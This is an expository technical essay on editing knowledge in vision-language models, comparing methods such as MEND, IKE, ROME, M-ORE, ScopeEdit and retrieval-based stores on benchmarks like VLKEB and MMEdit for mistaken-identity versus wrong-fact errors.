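Suppose a model names the wrong state for the city in a photograph. It may have recognized the wrong city, for example by taking a picture of Fort Smith for Wichita Falls and answering "Texas". Or it may have recognized Wichita Falls correctly but believe that the city is in Oklahoma. The two errors need different edits:

| Question | Photograph of Fort Smith, taken for Wichita Falls | Photograph of Wichita Falls, placed in Oklahoma |
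|---|---|---|
| With the photograph: "What city is this?" | Change to Fort Smith | Keep Wichita Falls |
| With the photograph: "Which state is this city in?" | Change to Arkansas | Change to Texas |
| No photograph: "In which state is Wichita Falls?" | Keep Texas | Change to Texas |

The question about the photograph's state gets a new answer in both cases, so an editor that receives only this question and its new answer cannot determine which of the other two answers to keep.

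Asking the other two questions before the edit would settle this. *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal* splits image questions this way, turning "Who is the author of the book in the image?" into "What is the book in the image?" and a text question about the author of that book. If a model gets both parts right but the combined question wrong, it has failed to connect them, and neither edit in the table addresses that failure.

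Wu and colleagues distinguish image-entity binding, which links a picture to a person or thing, from entity-entity relations, which are facts that link two entities. In benchmarks such as VLKEB, edits are meant to create a new binding, but an edit counts as successful whenever the model produces the new name. The model can instead produce that name by connecting the old name to the new one, which Wu and colleagues call entity identity confusion.

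In their Biden and Trump example, the text-only question about Biden's name tests for this unwanted link, and the questions about Biden's life test whether the old binding survives. A third set pairs Biden's photograph with questions about Trump's life to test whether the new binding works. The table gives the scores for LLaVA.

| Edit | New name given for the old subject, no image | Facts about the old subject, with image | Facts about the new subject, with image |
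|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning, late language layers | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuning, early language layers | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 |
| Fine-tuning, visual side | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| MEND, late language layers | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 |
| MEND, early language layers | 59.7 | 92.6 | 43.9 |
| MEND, visual side | 26.1 | 87.6 | 54.3 |
| IKE | 66.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |

A perfect edit would leave the first score at 26.1, lower the second and raise the third. Visual-side edits meet the first condition automatically, so their 14-point gain on facts about the new subject is better evidence that they changed what the model recognizes. Late language edits made those scores slightly worse.

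The gain does not extend to every model. On Qwen-VL, visual-side fine-tuning lowered the score for old facts from 72.6 to 35.0 but barely changed the score for new facts, which went from 31.7 to 32.1. The edit seems to have damaged the old binding without creating a usable new one. A low score for old facts therefore does not by itself show that an edit worked.

VLKEB's portability tests, which cover facts that follow from the new answer, give mixed support. On all five models, Huang and colleagues found higher portability after fine-tuning the visual side than after fine-tuning the language side (54 against 30 on LLaVA-1.5, for example). But language-side fine-tuning also does a lot of damage. MEND does less, and visual-side fine-tuning clearly outscored it only on LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2.

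Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA at different depths. Identity confusion stayed low for the first few language layers, rose quickly in the middle and approached 100% in the deepest ones. They suggest that the rise begins where the model has finished identifying the entity. Alternatively, late layers may be so close to the output that an edit there promotes the new name whatever the input. Either way, late language layers are a poor place to correct a mistaken identity. Early ones are better but not sufficient, since MEND's early edits left the old binding fully intact.

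### Keep text and image answers consistent

If the model has a fact about a city wrong, the correction should apply whether the user names the city or shows a picture of it. The 2025 study of transfer from text to images tested whether an edit made only in text also applies to images. In its main example, an edit changes the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* from John Fowles to William Gibson, and the model must then name the author when shown a photograph of the book's cover.

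The researchers built 3,676 such cases, 1,324 of them for testing, by adding pictures from a web search to an existing text benchmark. They also measured what they call stability, by asking the same kind of question about another subject, such as the author of *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Stability is thus a test on near neighbours. These are the results for text edits to LLaVA-1.5:

| Method | Edited fact, text question | Edited fact, image question | Image locality | Stability, image questions |
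|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.3 | 38.6 | 30.7 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 20.2 |
| MEND | 98.6 | 67.9 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| SERAC | 90.0 | 26.1 | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| ROME | 97.8 | 30.6 | 88.5 | 57.9 |

No method did well on all four measures. With fine-tuning and IKE, nearly every edit carried over to image questions, but most unrelated image answers changed too. ROME changed far fewer of those, but fewer than a third of its edits carried over. Fine-tuning's score of 99.3 is weak evidence that the model is consistent, because a model that answered "William Gibson" to any question about an author would also score high.

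To explain ROME's result, the researchers estimated which feed-forward neurons contribute to each answer. In one group of cases, at least 15% of the neurons that contributed to the image answer also contributed to the text answer, and ROME's text edits carried over to the image answer 76% of the time. In another group, the overlap was at most 5%, and only 1.5% of edits carried over. Apparently, a text edit can correct an image answer only if the model uses some of the same neurons for both. An editor could measure this overlap in advance and add an image example to the edit when the overlap is low.

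Adding image examples, however, reduces stability. When the researchers fine-tuned with the picture and question together, the edit succeeded about as often as before, but stability on image questions fell from 30.7 to 6.5. With MEND it fell from 46.1 to 14.4, although MEND's image edits also succeeded more often. The researchers think that editing with a picture encourages the model to memorize an answer for a particular kind of input. It therefore makes sense to start with text when correcting a factual error, and to add pictures only if the protected inputs include near neighbours.

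These findings suggest a different training objective for each kind of error. Let i be the photograph, n the question about the city's name, q the question about its state, and t the text-only question about the state of the city that the model originally named. KL(·) penalizes a change in the model's output on an input. For a mistaken identity, the loss could be:

L = −log p(new name | i, n) − log p(new city's state | i, q) + KL(t)

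For a wrong fact, it could be:

L = −log p(correct state | t) − log p(correct state | i, q) + KL(i, n)

A single objective cannot serve for both because the protected question in one loss has the same role as the edited question in the other. Each loss would also need terms for near neighbours and unrelated inputs. These formulas are only a sketch and do not guarantee that the model would produce the right answers through the right mechanism.

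### Protect visual and textual inputs separately

Protecting only text can direct an edit toward features that images use, as the leak formula showed. Adding images to the same sample can cause the opposite problem if their features are much larger. A feature five times as large adds 25 times as much to a sum of squares, so a shared statistic would mostly protect images and leave text answers exposed.

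Li and colleagues found such a difference in scale in Qwen3-VL, where the average output of the visual projection was 51.5, compared with 10.0 to 25.5 in representative feed-forward layers of the language model. Their joint editor, M-ORE, changes the connector's projection and the last seven language layers. Because of the difference in scale, it keeps separate statistics for each module it edits.

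M-ORE writes the change to each edited matrix as a product:

ΔW = B·A

A is a fixed matrix whose rows are perpendicular and of length 1. It defines the directions in which edits may act (512 of them on LLaVA-1.5). Only B changes, and it starts at zero. Each edit then takes three steps:

1. M-ORE computes the gradient G, which shows how the error on the new answer depends on B.
2. It looks for a change to B that stays close to an ordinary gradient step of size η but avoids directions that earlier inputs used heavily. A matrix S records that earlier use, and the change minimizes:

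   ‖ΔB + ηG‖² + tr(ΔB S ΔBᵀ)

The solution is ΔB = −ηGP, with P = (I + S)⁻¹. The method then averages the layer's inputs over the edit and a small locality sample, expresses the average in A's directions as a vector z, and adds zzᵀ to S for the next edit.

Inverting a matrix after every edit would be slow, so M-ORE updates P directly with the Sherman–Morrison formula:

new P = P − (P z zᵀ P) / (1 + zᵀ P z)

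In an example with two directions, S starts as the identity matrix, so P is 1/2 in both. If the first edit has z = (2, 0), S becomes diag(5, 1) and P becomes diag(1/6, 1/2). If the next gradient is equally strong in both directions, M-ORE moves a third as far in the direction already used as in the other.

S starts as λI, and Li and colleagues set λ to 2,000 for LLaVA-1.5. The squared inputs along a direction must add up to 2,001 before the step in that direction halves. The first edit is a small gradient step because S does not yet contain information about other images. M-ORE therefore learns what to protect during the series of edits, whereas MEND learns it beforehand.

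The difference in scale is a good reason to keep the two modules' statistics separate. But none of the reported ablations merges them while keeping the rest of M-ORE the same, so the experiments do not measure how much separating them improves image locality. Keeping A fixed does matter, since letting it change along with B lowered image locality after 100 caption edits from 89.7 to 44.4.

Separate statistics also do not distinguish similar pictures. Li and colleagues compared unrelated image questions whose answers changed after an edit with those whose answers stayed the same. Where answers changed, the pictures were more similar to the edited picture (average cosine similarity of 0.32, against 0.06), and the model had been less certain of its answers before the edit. The wording of these questions overlapped slightly less with the edit, so similar wording does not explain the changes.

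### Survive a long series of edits

A deployed model would need many corrections, and an editor that works once can fail quickly when applied repeatedly. Over ten successive edits on MMEdit's questions, MEND's reliability averaged 2.3% for BLIP-2 and 9.7% for LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues compared the weight changes in such a series on BLIP-2 and found that the later edits mostly changed the same weights in the same direction, so their effects accumulated.

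The next table gives results for longer series on LLaVA-1.5, again with MMEdit's questions. AlphaEdit's protected sample included images here.

| Method | Reliability, 10 edits | Reliability, 100 edits | Image locality, 10 edits | Image locality, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, language side | 90.0 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuning, visual side | 80.0 | 85.7 | 62.4 | 46.2 |
| MEND | 9.7 | 1.1 | 60.1 | 61.7 |
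| AlphaEdit | 74.7 | 71.3 | 91.5 | 77.7 |
| LiveEdit | 92.8 | 90.2 | 97.9 | 95.3 |
| M-ORE | 100.0 | 97.4 | 95.0 | 91.9 |

M-ORE installed more edits than LiveEdit, but LiveEdit, which stores edits separately behind a gate, preserved more image answers. Both were far more stable than MEND.

These scores are a lenient test of a long series of edits. According to the paper's formulas, M-ORE's reliability is the share of edits that work immediately after they are made, so a model could forget the first edit by the hundredth without lowering its score. The image locality score also fails to reveal gradual drift. The paper's scores for a single edit are even weaker evidence. Many of the caption scores on LLaVA-1.5 are multiples of 1/17, as one 17-token caption would produce, so they probably come from one case.

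A newer method from the same group is meant to control how far each edit spreads. In *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first examined M-ORE's successful edits on LLaVA-1.5. Of these, 62.2% also carried over to equivalent inputs and left unrelated answers alone. Another 28.6% did not carry over well enough, 7.2% changed unrelated answers too much, and 2.0% failed in both ways.

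Their editor, ScopeEdit, divides M-ORE's directions in the language layers into two perpendicular sets. It always writes to the local set, whose statistics come from the text. How strongly it writes to the shared set, which is meant to carry the edit over to other pictures and wordings, depends on a number between 0 and 1:

γ = σ(β(cos − τ)) · (shorter length / longer length)

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the picture and question vectors, and the last factor compares the vectors' lengths. The constant τ sets the threshold, and β sets how sharply γ rises around it.

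ScopeEdit's gate acts only during the edit, unlike the gates in SERAC or LiveEdit. Afterward, every input passes through the changed weights. The similarity between picture and question is also an uncertain guide to the edit's scope. For example, "Can you identify the location shown in the picture?" names no city, so its similarity to a photograph of Wichita Falls does not show which other photographs the edit should affect.

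In an ablation with 100 caption edits, always writing to the shared set at full strength lowered image locality from 91.6 to 89.8 and raised generality for new pictures from 86.5 to 89.8. The gate therefore modestly improves locality but modestly reduces generality. ScopeEdit's lead over M-ORE is uncertain. ScopeEdit averaged 92.6 across its five scores after 100 edits to LLaVA-1.5 on MMEdit's questions. The ScopeEdit paper reports 90.1 for M-ORE in this setting, but M-ORE's own paper reports 93.1.

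VLKEB is a harder test. Its sequential protocol measures whether an edit lasts after the model has received several others. Li and colleagues used this protocol to compare ScopeEdit and M-ORE with older methods. Each cell shows the scores after 1 edit and after 100.

| Method | BLIP-2, reliability | BLIP-2, image locality | LLaVA-1.5, reliability | LLaVA-1.5, image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
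| Fine-tuning, language side | 100 → 47 | 20 → 1 | 100 → 72 | 30 → 12 |
| Fine-tuning, visual side | 100 → 31 | 6 → 1 | 100 → 70 | 20 → 3 |
| SERAC | 90 → 91 | 2 → 2 | 99 → 99 | 2 → 2 |
| M-ORE | 99 → 73 | 12 → 9 | 95 → 93 | 57 → 52 |
| ScopeEdit | 98 → 81 | 13 → 11 | 100 → 94 | 53 → 51 |

The two joint editors largely solve the problem of repeated edits on LLaVA-1.5, where their scores fall by less than 7 points over 100 edits, but on BLIP-2 they lose many earlier edits. Their main weakness is already present after one edit, when they preserve about half of the image answers on LLaVA-1.5 and about an eighth on BLIP-2. MEND, which is trained beforehand, preserved roughly 90% on both models in VLKEB's single-edit test. An editor that combined MEND's training with M-ORE's stability would be a natural next step.

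### What a joint edit costs

Editing an additional module changes more weights that can affect other answers. Li and colleagues measured this by extending M-ORE to the last three layers of LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder. The table shows averages over 100 edits on MMEdit's questions.

| Edited modules | Reliability | Generality, new pictures | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector and language model | 97.4 | 85.4 | 91.9 |
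| Vision encoder and connector | 83.2 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| Vision encoder, connector and language model | 92.3 | 92.8 | 87.2 |

Editing the vision encoder as well helped the new answer carry over to other pictures, but it reduced reliability and image locality by about 5 points each. On captions, generality rose by only 2 points. For most corrections the losses seem to outweigh the gain, though editing both modules might make sense for an object that the model consistently fails to recognize.

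All other tasks that involve a picture also use the vision encoder, and locality questions cover only some of them. Li and colleagues tested edited versions of LLaVA-1.5 on MME, a benchmark of general visual abilities such as counting objects and reading text in pictures. With visual-side fine-tuning, performance declined steadily in several categories as the edits accumulated. After 100 MEND edits, accuracy at counting objects and at saying whether an object was present fell almost to zero. With M-ORE, scores stayed close to those of the unedited model, so the damage is avoidable, at least for edits to the connector and late language layers.

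An editor that learns what to protect also needs training examples of both kinds of error, with and without pictures, along with near neighbours that someone has checked. VisEdit and DualEdit needed a day or more of training even with simpler data. M-ORE and ScopeEdit skip this training and take about 0.9 seconds per edit, compared with 88 seconds for AlphaEdit, but they give up some performance on VLKEB.

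### The case for leaving the weights alone

The alternative is to store corrections outside the model and retrieve them for relevant questions. *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing* (2024) distinguishes storing new knowledge in the parameters from supplying it in the context, and notes that both work well for language models. Retrieval's advantage for a vision-language model is that one stored statement can serve both text and image questions, provided the system can match it to either.

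Supplied knowledge also seems easier to reason with. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, IKE scored highest for facts about the new subject on LLaVA and Qwen-VL. In the study of text edits, it answered 48.7% of the text questions that required a further step of reasoning, compared with 34.1% for ROME, the next best method. This lead nearly disappeared on image questions, where IKE scored 24.9 and MEND scored 24.5.

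M-ORE narrows the gap on VLKEB. Its portability on LLaVA-1.5 was 61, and it was still 61 after 100 edits. That is close to the 63 Huang and colleagues measured for IKE and well above SERAC's 41 to 45. This is the strongest result for joint editing because it suggests that changing the weights can make related facts follow from a corrected picture.

Retrieval makes individual edits easier to remove. BalancEdit, by Guo and colleagues, stores each edit as a separate codebook entry and leaves the model's own weights unchanged, so deleting one entry should leave the others intact. M-ORE adds all its edits to the same matrices, and each later edit depends on the earlier ones, so removing one cleanly would be difficult. But a retrieval store and the time needed to search it grow with every correction, while the computation M-ORE needs per edit stays constant.

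Retrieval also depends on finding the right entry. IKE, which has no gate, preserved only 1% of unrelated image answers in the study of text edits. SERAC kept its reliability through 100 VLKEB edits, but its score on rephrased questions fell from 97 to 70 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 89 to 35 on BLIP-2. Its text-only classifier probably confused stored edits with similar questions but different pictures. The store needs a gate that compares both picture and question, though such gates still make errors on near neighbours.

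For corrections that arrive one at a time, a gated store is currently safer because a wrong entry is easy to remove and the original weights remain available. Changing both modules makes more sense when the model repeatedly misrecognizes a whole class of things and the correction has to work in situations that no stored entry covers. There should then also be enough pictures to train the edit and to keep it from affecting things that look similar.
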